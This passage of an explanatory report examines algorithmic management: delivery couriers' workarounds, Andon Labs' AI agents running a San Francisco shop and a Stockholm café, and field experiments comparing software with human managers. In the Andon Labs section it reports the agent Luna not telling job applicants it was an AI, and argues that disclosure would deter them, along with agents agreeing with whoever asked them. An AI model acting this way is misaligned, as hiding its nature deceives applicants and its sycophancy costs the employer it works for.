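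The study measured how much supportive practices, such as training and fair pay, improved performance by making workers feel that the platform was committed to them. This effect was 0.088 among workers who reported the least algorithmic control, 0.041 in the middle and 0.092 among those who reported the most. This U-shaped pattern does not show that performance itself falls and then rises as control increases. The corresponding effect on wellbeing was positive and about the same at every level of control.

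The evidence for the "murky middle" is thin. The survey asked how intense the control was but not how clear the rules were, so the explanation for the U-shaped pattern remains a guess. Workers answered once and rated their own performance. Their control scores ran only from about 2.5 to 4.25 on a five-point scale, so even the "low" group reported a fair amount of control. The U also disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between workers with a simpler, linear method. They take this as proof that the simpler method is inadequate, but it also shows that the result depends on the method. Platforms have good reasons to explain their rules, but this study is weak evidence that doing so would make strict control productive.

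### How workers' tricks change the app

Some workers find ways around the software, as Amazon's stowers do with their scanners. Dasgupta and colleagues conducted 37 interviews about these workarounds with 17 current and former managers at food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers described a contest in which couriers find a gap and the company closes it.

| What couriers did | How platforms responded |
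|---|---|
| Refused orders until the app raised the fee | Capped the fee, at £45 in one company |
| Faked their GPS location | Released new versions of the app and planned a code to scan at the restaurant |
| Shared or duplicated accounts | Checked couriers' faces at intervals |
| Marked food as delivered but kept it | Required a two-digit code from the customer |

One manager said that the two-digit code cut false deliveries from about 2% to about 0.2%. But every courier now has to take time to get the code, and the fee cap applies even to couriers who never refused an order. The researchers conclude that couriers who exploit a gap in the system end up testing it for free, which leaves workers as a whole with less room to manoeuvre.

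That conclusion fits some of these tricks better than others. Refusing a low fee is a form of bargaining, but keeping a customer's dinner is theft. Most couriers probably gain from stopping such theft, since a delivery code also protects honest couriers from false complaints. The managers made a similar distinction between gaming, fraud and strikes.

They also described how platforms penalise offenders. One company first informs the courier, then warns them, then blocks the account temporarily, and finally blocks it permanently. Another blocked drivers for a couple of hours as soon as its software detected something suspicious, so that cheating would cost them more than it earned. These short blocks seem to be automated, and a worker flagged by mistake loses income before anyone can review the case.

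Strikes are harder for software to handle. When too few couriers are working, one platform automatically removes restaurants from the app so customers don't order meals that nobody will deliver. It also stops updating its software during a strike, in case a fault makes the strikers look more powerful than they are. One manager put the loss from a strike before Valentine's Day at about 13,000 and called it "peanuts". Yet managers worried about what investors would think, and another manager said an algorithm "can't fix" a collective refusal to work. Some platforms therefore talk to unions or couriers' representatives.

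This suggests that open protest is more likely to win concessions than a private trick, which works only until the company notices it. But the evidence comes from managers, and ten of the 17 had worked at the same company. They may understate what strikes cost, and they can't report tricks they never discovered.

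## Two shops managed by AI agents

The software at Uber and the delivery platforms handles some of a manager's tasks under rules that people wrote. In the spring of 2026 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents behave when they run real businesses, gave agents almost all of a manager's job at two shops with human staff. An agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and another called Mona manages Andon Café in Stockholm. In July Andon Labs dismissed a San Francisco worker on Luna's recommendation. It said that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee.

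### Money, tools and staff

According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It runs the shop through the card, email, a phone line and the security cameras. Customers order by picking up a blue telephone and talking to Luna.

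Luna had $61,186 left by mid-August, according to LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), which draws on TIME magazine's reporting and Andon Labs' own research. It had used about $39,000 in five months. Some of that will have gone on stock and fittings, so it isn't all a trading loss, but the shop hasn't made a profit and Andon Labs says it never expected one. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* cites an Associated Press report that Mona, at the café, had spent most of a budget of just over $21,000 by mid-May and taken about $5,700 in sales.

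The shop's money had been running down since the spring, so the dismissal can't have caused most of its losses. But the title of the OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, presents the losses as a result of the dismissal.

Press reports disagree about which language model Luna runs on. The Next Web names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, as does a New York Times headline from the shop's launch, which Ben's Bites reproduces. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), which quotes Andon Labs' blog post of 14 August about the dismissal, names Claude Opus 4.8. Most likely, Andon Labs upgraded the model between April and August, and The Next Web repeated the older name. If so, Luna has run on at least two models, and the one that excused late arrivals in the spring may not be the one that recommended the dismissal.

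Andon Labs legally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. When it launched the shop, it promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", adding "For now", according to Fortune (2026). The shop has two full-time workers, according to Fortune, and Pirate Wires spoke to a part-timer who was one of three people Luna had hired before the dismissal.

Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's name, describes how the agent and the company share the work. Luna makes dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, stock and shifts, mostly without human input, so most of its decisions about shifts are automated. It asks "the Board" when a tool breaks, when it lacks an ability or when it is unsure about strategy. This arrangement works only if the agent recognises a problem, and an agent that has just excused a late arrival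 is unlikely to report it as a problem.

### Leave, rotas and pay

Luna and Mona approved all 26 time-off requests they received, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site relaying a report by The Decoder. LobsterBlog adds that seven of the requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the store closed. The staffing check in ordinary leave software would have refused all seven or sent them to a person.

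This was good for the workers, who got every day they asked for. Andon Labs bore the cost and could treat it as research. If a shop that depended on its sales closed at short notice seven times in a few months, its owner would soon tighten the rules or cut somebody's hours.

The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Método Viral, another technology site, describes a rapid series of attempted corrections that came close to what people would call panic. Ordinary scheduling software is much less likely to lose a rota because it keeps it in a database, while an agent may keep it in notes or messages that it has to find again.

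Luna also let an employee who was saving for a car work every day in May. LobsterBlog says this broke California labour law, while The Hustle says Luna "nearly" did. TechFeed explains that the state can require extra pay when someone works seven days in a row, so whether the schedule was legal may depend on what Andon Labs paid. Luna approved the shifts without checking the law, whereas scheduling programs treat legal limits as fixed. The worker wanted the hours, and a manager who knew the rule could have offered six days a week or budgeted for the extra pay.

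Luna later wrote that it had been "optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one". A language model's explanation of its past behaviour is newly generated text and may not describe what produced the decision.

The agents were also generous with money, paying above market rates and raising their offers when applicants asked. Luna offered to send an employee money through Venmo, a payment app where it had no account.

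The same tendency to agree with whoever was asking, whether a customer or an employee, had cost an earlier shop money. Anthropic reported that in Project Vend, an experiment it ran with Andon Labs in its own lunchroom, staff persuaded an agent called Claudius to sell tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Better tools and a newer model later eliminated most of the shop's loss-making weeks, according to The Next Web, but Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts and impostors.

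Other models would not all have been as lenient. Andon Labs gave several models situations where the interests of staff and the business conflicted. GLM 5.2 sided with the employee 63% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time. An employer choosing a model is therefore also choosing how generous the manager will be. A model's leaning is harder to see than an attendance-points threshold, which somebody has to choose and can publish. The leaning can also change when the model is upgraded.

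### Hiring

Luna advertised the first jobs on the website Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone, offering some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Método Viral argues that applicants' enthusiasm could have made up for their inexperience, and that a human recruiter would probably have taken that enthusiasm into account. That may be true, but many shop managers also insist on experience.

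Luna didn't always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked, which is harder to defend. It said that mentioning this in the advertisement would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Some people would rather not work for software, and they might not find out until they had spent time on an interview.

After the dismissal, Luna looked for a replacement. According to TechFeed, one application raised several concerns, including frequent job changes, which Luna took as a sign of broad experience. Luna recommended hiring the applicant. Andon Labs replayed the choice 21 times across several models, and every run gave the same recommendation.

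The company then reminded the models how the dismissed worker had behaved, and in 18 of the 21 runs they chose to check references before hiring. Luna tried but could not reach any of the referees. It gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring. In the replays, 17 of 21 runs did the same. Andon Labs finally required one confirmed reference, and the applicant didn't get the job because none had been confirmed.

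The reminder made the models plan more carefully, but most of them dropped the precaution when it became inconvenient. The company's fixed condition stayed in force. An employer that uses an agent for hiring could likewise let the agent talk to applicants while an ordinary program blocks the contract until the references are in. This wouldn't show whether the applicant was a bad choice, which nobody can know now. The extra caution may also turn away good applicants, since a person with no reachable referees may still be a good shop assistant.

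### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

Staff at the shop arrived late without permission 27 times, and Luna answered "no worries" each time. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those late shifts, the worker was alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late.

Luna had drawn up an employee handbook six days before hiring the worker, under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. But according to Andon Labs, the handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory.

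A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent that runs for months produces far more than that. The surrounding software stores the older text, and the agent has to search for it. If nothing prompts a search, a stored rule has no effect. Luna probably received each late arrival as a separate, minor event with an easy reply, but applying the handbook's rule required counting them. Luna had also logged only six of the 17 late arrivals. TechFeed reports that Andon Labs considers this typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions well but are poor at retaining knowledge over long periods and acting unprompted.

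A timekeeping program like Cook County's applies its rule every time someone clocks in. This worker was late for about three of every four shifts, so such a program would have produced the written warning around the fourth shift. Under the scale at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital, where the eighth incident leads to termination, the job would have ended around the eleventh shift. Fixed rules would have been harsher than Luna, but the worker would have known early that the job was at risk.

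Several accounts together allow a reconstruction of the dismissal.

| Stage | What people at Andon Labs did | What Luna did |
|---|---|---|
| During the 23 shifts | Left attendance to Luna | Logged six late arrivals and let the other 11 pass |
| First prompt | Asked Luna for "a deep memory search" for its guidelines, and to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit" | Found the handbook and proposed only a warning |
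| Added information | Pointed out that formal talks, including a written warning, had already taken place | Went through the whole record and recommended dismissal |
| Outcome | Reviewed the recommendation and carried it out | Began looking for a replacement |

Besides the worker's lateness, Luna's final recommendation cited buying food for private use on the company card, ignoring instructions and leaving the shop floor without permission. Luna also set out an alternative to dismissal, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

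Reports conflict over whether the worker had received any warnings. The Next Web reports that Luna gave progressive warnings and arranged extra training over several months. Goryachev (2026) writes in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule* that Luna gave none. According to LobsterBlog and TechFeed, Andon Labs also counted no warnings after any of the 27 late arrivals. The company's count deserves more weight because the company holds the records and the finding reflects badly on its own agent. However, TechFeed and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* both report that a member of staff told the agent about earlier warnings. Both accounts could be true if people at Andon Labs gave those warnings, or if the warnings were about something other than lateness.

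The handbook promised a written warning before any dismissal, so whether the worker received one matters for procedural fairness. If the worker heard only "no worries", the company skipped a published step, and the worker had good reason to think that arriving late was acceptable. In that case, Luna's leniency would have done the worker more harm than an early warning.

### Who made the decision

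The headlines attributed the firing to the software. Perrigo's TIME article, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026), is typical. Andon Labs also called the firing "Luna's decision", but admitted that "we had to remind her to act".

Luna's output was a recommendation, because the worker would have kept the job if nobody had acted on it. People at Andon Labs raised the question, supplied the information that changed Luna's answer, reviewed the result and carried it out. LobsterBlog argues that Luna recommended dismissal only after a manager had made clear that the company wanted it.

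That criticism is partly right. Asking whether someone is "really the right fit" suggests an answer, and Luna had readily agreed with staff and applicants. But learning of the earlier warnings was also a legitimate reason to change the recommendation, because under the handbook a worker who has already had a written warning and is late again may lose the job. A single conversation can't show how much each influence mattered. Andon Labs could test this by giving a model the same facts along with a hint that the manager hoped to keep the worker. If the model then recommended the final warning, the hint would account for much of the recommendation.

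There is also a case for attributing more of the decision to Luna. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that the company would step in over an illegal or unethical decision and didn't think this was one. Someone who reviews recommendations on that basis will approve many they would not have made themselves. Luna had offered two lawful options, an improvement plan and dismissal. If Andon Labs would have accepted the improvement plan just as readily, Luna's preference for dismissal decided the outcome.

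It is fairest to say that Andon Labs dismissed the worker on the advice of an agent it had prompted. The company had the authority, time and information for a real human review, and as the legal employer it remains responsible for the dismissal. It kept its promise that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone, but only because people did much of the work of reaching the decision.

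The claim that this was a first is also too broad. Years earlier, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system in Baltimore generated terminations without input from supervisors, and a date in a database was enough to end Ibrahim Diallo's job. Scottish Legal News more precisely describes Luna's case as the first known one in which a large language model made such a decision. The older, simpler programs had more power over the outcome than Luna did.

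### Seven models and the same worker

Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal in all three runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and Andon Labs didn't explain why. After an X user predicted that the older GPT-4o would not fire anyone, Andon Labs tested it too, and it chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

Three runs are weak evidence about any single model. A model that recommends dismissal half the time has a one-in-eight chance of doing so in all three runs, and one that recommends it a third of the time has a 30% chance of never doing so. But if all seven models had a 50% chance of recommending dismissal in each run, the chance that four or more would recommend it every time would be below 1%, so several of them do seem to favour dismissal in this case.

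According to The Star, Andon Labs concluded that the most advanced models would have made the same decision as Luna and that weaker ones would have been more hesitant. GPT-4o, which was reluctant to dismiss anyone, fits that pattern. Users and critics had called the model sycophantic, or too eager to agree, and TechFeed notes that its reluctance is consistent with this criticism but doesn't prove a connection. Seven models are too few to establish that more capable models are less hesitant, particularly since developers also train their models differently.

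The replays are some evidence that Luna's judgement mattered, because different models gave different advice on the same case. They are much weaker evidence about Luna's main failure, because a model that receives the case as a question doesn't have to notice that a colleague is always late, remember that a rule exists and raise the matter itself. To test that, Andon Labs would need to run each model for weeks with a simulated worker who keeps arriving late and see whether the model ever acts.

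Petersson told reporters that developers are increasingly training models to be more ruthless and follow goals, and that a future in which such models can fire people may be one that "humans don't want to live in". His own shop had the opposite problem. He thinks a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier". Choosing a different model would not easily fix either problem. A stricter model with Luna's memory might record some workers' late arrivals, lose track of others', and punish only the workers whose lateness it had recorded.

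### Working for Luna and Mona

Not all of the shop's staff have been grateful for the leave and pay. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that, after the dismissal, workers described having an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting". People can like their terms and still object to software having a say over their jobs, especially when it has just advised their employer to dismiss a colleague. The part-timer who spoke to Pirate Wires had worked at the shop since it opened and was still there after the dismissal. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* later interviewed the staff about the fallout.

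The baristas in Stockholm complained mainly about Mona's competence. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona's first week of stocktaking, when it ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame". They evidently don't fear Mona much, though this may be more because a human employer guarantees their pay than because of anything Mona does.

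The agents also limited what workers could do on their own. Staff at Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, could get almost any day off, but nobody had authorised them to take cash or cards. When two psychiatrists, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy mugs there in June while Luna was offline, the employee couldn't complete the sale. The pair then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, which sent payment links that didn't work and sometimes failed to reply, and the mugs arrived broken.

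Luna can watch the shop through its security cameras. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), another entry in the database, counts this as a direct harm to workers' rights. Managers at many shops look at camera recordings, and whether Luna's use of them is worse depends on how closely it watches individuals and what it does with the information. The lateness record suggests that Luna made little use of the cameras, at least for attendance.

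Swedish worker-protection authorities took an interest in the café, and Fortune reports that it passed their inspection. This is some evidence that a business with an AI manager can meet legal standards when a company run by people supports it.

### Limits of the experiment

Both workplaces are very small, and most of the evidence on discipline comes from one worker. With a different first hire, Luna might never have needed the handbook that summer. The staff also knew they were part of an experiment, and their guaranteed pay may have changed how they behaved, since workers whose wages don't depend on sales have less reason to worry about opening an hour late.

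Andon Labs also had no third shop with the same budget and a human manager to serve as a rough benchmark. Petersson's belief that a human would have dismissed the worker sooner is plausible, but many human managers also put up with lateness for months because they are short of staff or dislike confrontation. The best evidence on how people respond to an AI manager comes from controlled experiments, which use much larger groups but far shorter jobs.

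Andon Labs looks for ways that agents fail, so it has a reason to publicise mishaps such as the eggs. It also sells a vision of businesses that run themselves. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, the company's profile with the start-up investor, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage", and a boast about the first AI to fire a person suits that pitch. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that the shop has no clear purpose beyond marketing the start-up, and concedes that reporting on it helps the company.

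Andon Labs disclosed that it had to remind Luna of the rule, that Luna first proposed a warning, and that people carried out the dismissal. These details are more trustworthy because they weaken the headline, and a company that only wanted to show off an autonomous boss would have left them out.

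## Experiments comparing software with a human boss

Controlled experiments allow a comparison with a human manager, which Andon Labs' two shops lacked. Researchers can separately vary who makes the decisions and who workers believe makes them. Software may make better or worse decisions than a manager, and workers may react to the word "algorithm" whatever the software decides.

### Identical pick lists from a person and a machine

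In 2019 the Chinese online retailer Alibaba let researchers use one of its warehouses to test how workers respond to believing that an algorithm, rather than a person, assigns their tasks. Pickers there work through a "pick list" of about 20 items and then get another. They care how the lists are shared out because some involve heavier items or longer walks. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) randomly split the pickers into two groups for 15 days. Half scanned a barcode to get each list, apparently from an algorithm, and half got their lists from a person. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups.

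The pickers who thought an algorithm had chosen their lists rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average picker in that group gave a higher rating than about 84% of the other group. The pickers in the algorithm group also worked 16–18% faster. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* gives 18% as the raw difference and 16% as the difference after adjusting for the workers' demographics, the time of day and the workload. The pickers most sensitive to fairness sped up the most, which supports the idea that feeling fairly treated made people work faster.

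The researchers recorded nearly 4,500 pick lists, but from only 50 workers. With about 25 people in each group, a few unusually quick pickers could distort the result. A second field experiment with different workers produced similar results, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

It is harder to tell which group changed its pace. Before the experiment, pickers took a printed list from a pile on a table, so both the barcode and the person handing out lists were new. The algorithm may have encouraged the pickers who used it, or the other group may have slowed down because they suspected the person of favouritism, an example Olin Blog (2021) gives of what can make a worker feel unfairly treated. If the second explanation is right, a warehouse whose staff already draw lists from a pile would gain little from the software.

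The pickers worked faster and felt the process was fairer, but they earned an hourly wage, so Alibaba gained the extra output without paying them more.

### When the software really chooses

The Alibaba experiment could not show whether an algorithm assigns work better than a manager, because both groups had the same rule. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested this at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where legal analysts prepare cases against firms that may have broken environmental rules. Cases expire if the agency takes too long after bringing charges.

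Team leaders normally decide which analyst gets which case. During the second half of 2023, the agency also used a program designed to maximize the number of cases finished in the time available while evening out workloads. The researchers randomly assigned analysts to get their cases from the program or from their managers, and followed 95 analysts and 1,405 cases.

Managers' analysts finished about 40% of their cases on time. The program's analysts finished about 5 percentage points fewer, a drop of roughly one in eight. The researchers found no difference in fines or in how often firms appealed and won, so the program's analysts didn't make up for finishing fewer cases on time by doing better work.

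Unlike the program, the managers knew which analysts wrote well and which coped with deadlines, and they gave complex cases to experienced analysts. The program used a case's complexity to estimate how long it would take, and it drew up lists for 34 analysts whom the agency hadn't yet hired.

An invented example shows how this can matter even when everyone gets the same number of cases. Two analysts have 20 working days each to finish two complex cases and four simple ones. The veteran needs 8 days for a complex case and 4 for a simple one, and the newcomer needs 20 and 5. If each takes one complex case and two simple ones, the veteran finishes in 16 days, but the newcomer has 30 days of work and finishes at least one case late. A manager who knows them gives the veteran both complex cases and one simple one, which take 20 days. The newcomer gets the other three simple cases, which take 15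 days, and the two analysts finish all six on time.

The same experiment tested a milder use of software, in which the program suggested dates for finishing each stage of randomly chosen cases. Analysts could ignore the dates, yet timely completion rose by about 4 points, mostly on cases that managers had assigned. In this experiment, giving people information improved results, while software that replaced their judgement made them worse.

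Ferreira and Cermeño León warn against generalising their findings to every algorithm. The agency had just taken on dozens of temporary staff, which made knowledge of individuals unusually valuable. A program with records of each analyst's speed, or one that managers could override, might have done better. Knowledge of individuals probably matters less in a warehouse, where most pickers can handle most lists.

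### Better feedback that workers trusted less

In *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) separated the quality of software's output from workers' reactions to it. They used data from a large Asian lender's call centre, where staff phone borrowers to collect overdue payments. The 265 participants were new recruits on probation, and each got a daily email that pointed out mistakes in the previous day's calls and suggested better wording.

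The company randomly varied whether AI or a manager wrote the feedback and, separately, which of the two it named as the author. Some recruits therefore got AI feedback labeled as a manager's, and others got a manager's feedback labeled as AI. The table shows how much the average recruit collected per day over the month, in local currency.

| | Label said "AI" | Label said "a manager" |
|---|---|---|
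| AI wrote the feedback | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| A manager wrote the feedback | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Recruits with AI feedback collected 12.9% more on average than those with managers' feedback. Recruits who believed the email came from AI collected 5.4% less on average, regardless of who had written it. The second effect offsets part of the first, so a company that openly used AI would collect about 7% more than one that openly used managers (11,212 against 10,489).

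The AI's emails listed about 24 mistakes each, compared with 11 in the managers' emails, and suggested more ways to fix each one. Recruits with AI feedback eliminated about 18 of their first-week mistakes by the fourth week if they thought a manager had written it, but only 14 if it was labeled as AI. In a survey afterwards, those who saw the AI label trusted the feedback less and worried more that AI would replace them.

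Tong and colleagues recommend explaining what the AI is for rather than concealing its use, even though the recruits whom the company had misled about it collected the most. They also suggest giving AI feedback to veterans and human feedback to novices, because being told that feedback came from AI did less harm among recruits who had been at the company longer. But nobody in the experiment had worked there for more than seven months, so it can't show how veterans would react. It also couldn't measure the damage to trust if staff discovered the deception.

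Workers may also change *how* they work if they know software will judge them. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people in the United States to write captions for 20 photographs. Participants earned a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. The researchers truthfully told one randomly chosen group that ChatGPT would rank the captions and the other group that a person would.

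People with the AI judge wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters compared with 229, and spent nine seconds less on each. Signs of outside help, mainly pasted text, rose from about 10% to 20%. Among captions of the same length, those written for the AI scored 0.12–0.21 standard deviations lower. Captions with outside help tended to be better, so outside help doesn't explain the lower scores.

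The participants may have guessed that software rewards length, much as Amazon's stowers know that a scanner counts scans. The experiment doesn't show that the captions were worse overall, because the AI's group also wrote more. Even if they were worse, many employers would accept a small loss of quality for the saving, since grading all the captions cost $11.67 with AI and $6,480 with graduate students.

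### A verdict from an algorithm or a researcher

In the experiments at Alibaba and the lender, workers' beliefs about who was in charge changed their performance, but in opposite directions. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *Toward human-centered AI management*, found no effect. They hired 504 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to complete a 100-question personality test. They told each participant that either an algorithm or a researcher would judge whether the participant had taken the test seriously, and that a $1.30 bonus depended on the judgment.

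Under the algorithm, 63.9% of participants took the test seriously, compared with 64.3% under the researcher. The data were about 26 times as likely if the type of manager made no difference as under the alternative hypothesis tested, which is stronger evidence of no difference than a statistically insignificant result alone. Effort, enjoyment and sense of autonomy didn't differ either.

The next day, 363 participants came back for their results, and the researchers deliberately gave half of them the wrong verdict. Conscientious workers who lost the bonus called this equally unfair whether an algorithm or a person had judged them, and they were equally willing to do a similar task again. The researchers later told everyone the truth and paid the conscientious workers.

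The test leaves little room for a manager to affect performance, though, because it took only about 15 minutes and scores depended on whether people read the questions. The researchers add that their result doesn't justify using AI managers without telling workers.

### Lower pay without complaint

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, studied how workers respond when software pays them less than a person would. They built a workplace inside Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make things from them. The 382 workers already played the game. Each had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe while a manager's character watched. After each attempt the manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced. These ratings paid nothing, 20 cents and 50 cents respectively,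 whereas the bonus in the previous experiment was all or nothing.

The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of four kinds of manager. The human managers were highly skilled players. One AI judged workers by rules about how quickly they progressed towards the pickaxe, and another was trained on people's ratings of recorded games. In the fourth group, a human decided after seeing the rule-based AI's recommendation.

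| Who gave the rating | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers rating themselves beforehand | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28¢ (if paid on this rating) |
| Human manager | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29¢ |
| Human advised by the rule-based AI | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26¢ |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18¢ |
| AI trained on rated games | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11¢ |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than the human managers, mainly because it almost never rated anyone as advanced. Yet its workers felt as fairly treated as those with human managers and stayed as motivated. Workers felt much less fairly treated when a human rated their skill below their own estimate than when the rating matched it. A disappointing rating from the rule-based AI made less difference. The researchers think people take a machine's judgement less personally, and call the result a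 route to "silent exploitation".

The other AI paid 60% less than the humans, and its workers felt less fairly treated and lost motivation. The experiment can't show whether this was due to the deeper pay cut, that AI's way of judging people, or both.

The phrase "tolerate lower pay" needs qualification. Everyone also received a fixed $7.80, so the average worker under the rule-based AI earned about $8.34 in total, only 4% less than the $8.67 under a human. The human managers were also generous with the researchers' money, rating 46% of attempts as advanced although only 31% of workers had claimed that level. Most importantly, workers under the AI could not see what the human managers paid, so they accepted a somewhat lower rating than they might have hoped for without knowing that they would have earned more under a human. An Uber driver who can't see the passenger's fare is in a similar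 position, so the finding is most worrying for workplaces where pay is hard to compare.

The workers also had no way to talk to each other. A study of Wikipedia published in MIS Quarterly in 2026 suggests that people who can do so may be more likely to speak up. *The rise of the bot boss*, a University of Colorado article (Hill, 2026), describes the study, in which Jason Thatcher and four colleagues analysed weeks of public debate about ClueBot, a program that deletes edits it classifies as vandalism. When Wikipedia introduced it in 2010, it caught about 70% of vandalism but sometimes deleted good-faith edits. Editors complained to the committee that controlled the bot's powers. The developers then refined its rules, limited its authority and added formal ways to challenge its decisions, and its error rate later fell.

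The Wikipedia case study had no control group, so it can't show that editors objected more to a bot than they would have to a strict human. Wikipedia's editors are also volunteers, so they lose no wages if they protest or leave. But they could read each other's complaints, and a committee had the power to act on them. The Minecraft workers had no such committee and couldn't see each other's complaints, which may partly explain why they stayed quiet.

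### What people say and how they behave

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan also surveyed 488 people in Britain. Two-thirds disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, about twice the share who objected to AI assistants or co-workers. Their experiment, however, found no change in morale under an AI manager.

Researchers offer several explanations for why people may misjudge how they would feel under an AI manager. People are poor at predicting their feelings and underestimate how well they adapt. Most have never had an AI manager, so they rely on news coverage, which is largely negative. They may also answer the easier question of whether they want to switch now, rather than how they would feel after a year. Workers who already have an AI manager may instead exaggerate their satisfaction if they fear that their employer will see their answers.

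Another explanation is that the survey and the experiment were about different things. In the survey, people who expected AI managers to take away their autonomy or leave them no way to appeal were much less likely to accept them. Doubts about the AI's competence mattered far less. The respondents seem to have objected mostly to the power an AI boss would have over them. The algorithm in the experiment decided only one $1.30 bonus, so someone could sensibly oppose AI managers in general and still complete a personality test for this one.

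In other experiments, what people said about an algorithmic boss matched how they worked. Recruits at the Asian lender distrusted the AI label and collected less money. At Alibaba, workers liked what appeared to be an algorithm and worked faster. More than 200 Americans who imagined being pickers in the same warehouse also thought the algorithm fairer, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Attitudes to AI bosses depend on the task, and researchers have proposed three main reasons.

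Believing that software is impartial makes people more accepting of it. Bing Bai, who led the Alibaba study, said in McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* that workers value algorithms especially in labour-intensive jobs where they care about equality. *Perceived Fairness of Human Managers Compared with Artificial Intelligence* (Qin, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment in which employees considered AI fairer and more accurate than the average human manager at evaluating structured work.

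Workers can misjudge how fair software is. Alibaba's pickers thought the algorithm was fairer than a person, although the same rule produced everyone's lists. Workers in the Minecraft experiment did not consider the AI unfair, although it almost never gave the top rating. A high score for perceived fairness is therefore weak evidence that work or pay is shared fairly.

Loss of status counts against AI managers. In five studies, Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024, *Algorithmic management diminishes status*) found that people expect algorithmic management to lower their standing with others. An experiment on Mechanical Turk can hardly produce this loss because the work is anonymous, whereas in an ordinary job colleagues and friends know who the boss is.

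The third reason is *lack of empathy*. In the British survey, 73% objected to AI managers whose role was to understand workers' feelings. Assigning pick lists or rating a pickaxe needs little empathy, so these experiments provide almost no evidence of how a worker would feel asking software for time off after a death in the family.

The label may have helped at Alibaba because pickers worried that a person might play favourites, and an algorithm removed that worry. It may have hurt at the lender because the recruits were on probation in an industry that was considering replacing staff with AI, and the label reminded them of that possibility. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two workplaces differed in many other ways.

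### An hour's task and a lasting job

Experiments tend either to be realistic or to put a worker's pay at stake. In the six described here, the software usually controlled little time and money.

| Experiment | Length | What the software's output affected |
|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and Cermeño León | About five months | Which cases an analyst handled |
| Tong and colleagues | One month | Advice on telephone calls |
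| Bai and colleagues | 15 days | Which items a picker collected |
| Almog and colleagues | About 75 minutes | Bonuses of up to $20 |
| Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues | About 40 minutes | Bonuses of up to $1.50 |
| Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan | A 15-minute test and a result the next day | A $1.30 bonus |

The software could not fire anyone in any of these experiments. At the lender, the personnel department still made all promotion and dismissal decisions, so the recruits' fear of replacement came from the AI label, not from any power the AI had over them. An AI that could issue warnings might frighten people more, or reassure those who expected a human manager to be biased.

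The tasks were also simpler than the work in many jobs. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 70% of experiments on generative AI use simple, well-defined tasks. Of the experiments in this section, only the one in Peru involved complex, varied work, and there the software did worse than the managers.

Short experiments can overstate or understate a system's harms. Distrust may fade as people get used to a system and find its advice useful, in which case a month-long study at a call centre would overstate the harm. Other problems build up over time. In Peru, the gap between the program's analysts and the managers' analysts widened as unfinished cases accumulated, so a two-week study would have missed much of it. Strain injuries, exhaustion and tricks like those of Amazon's stowers also develop over months.

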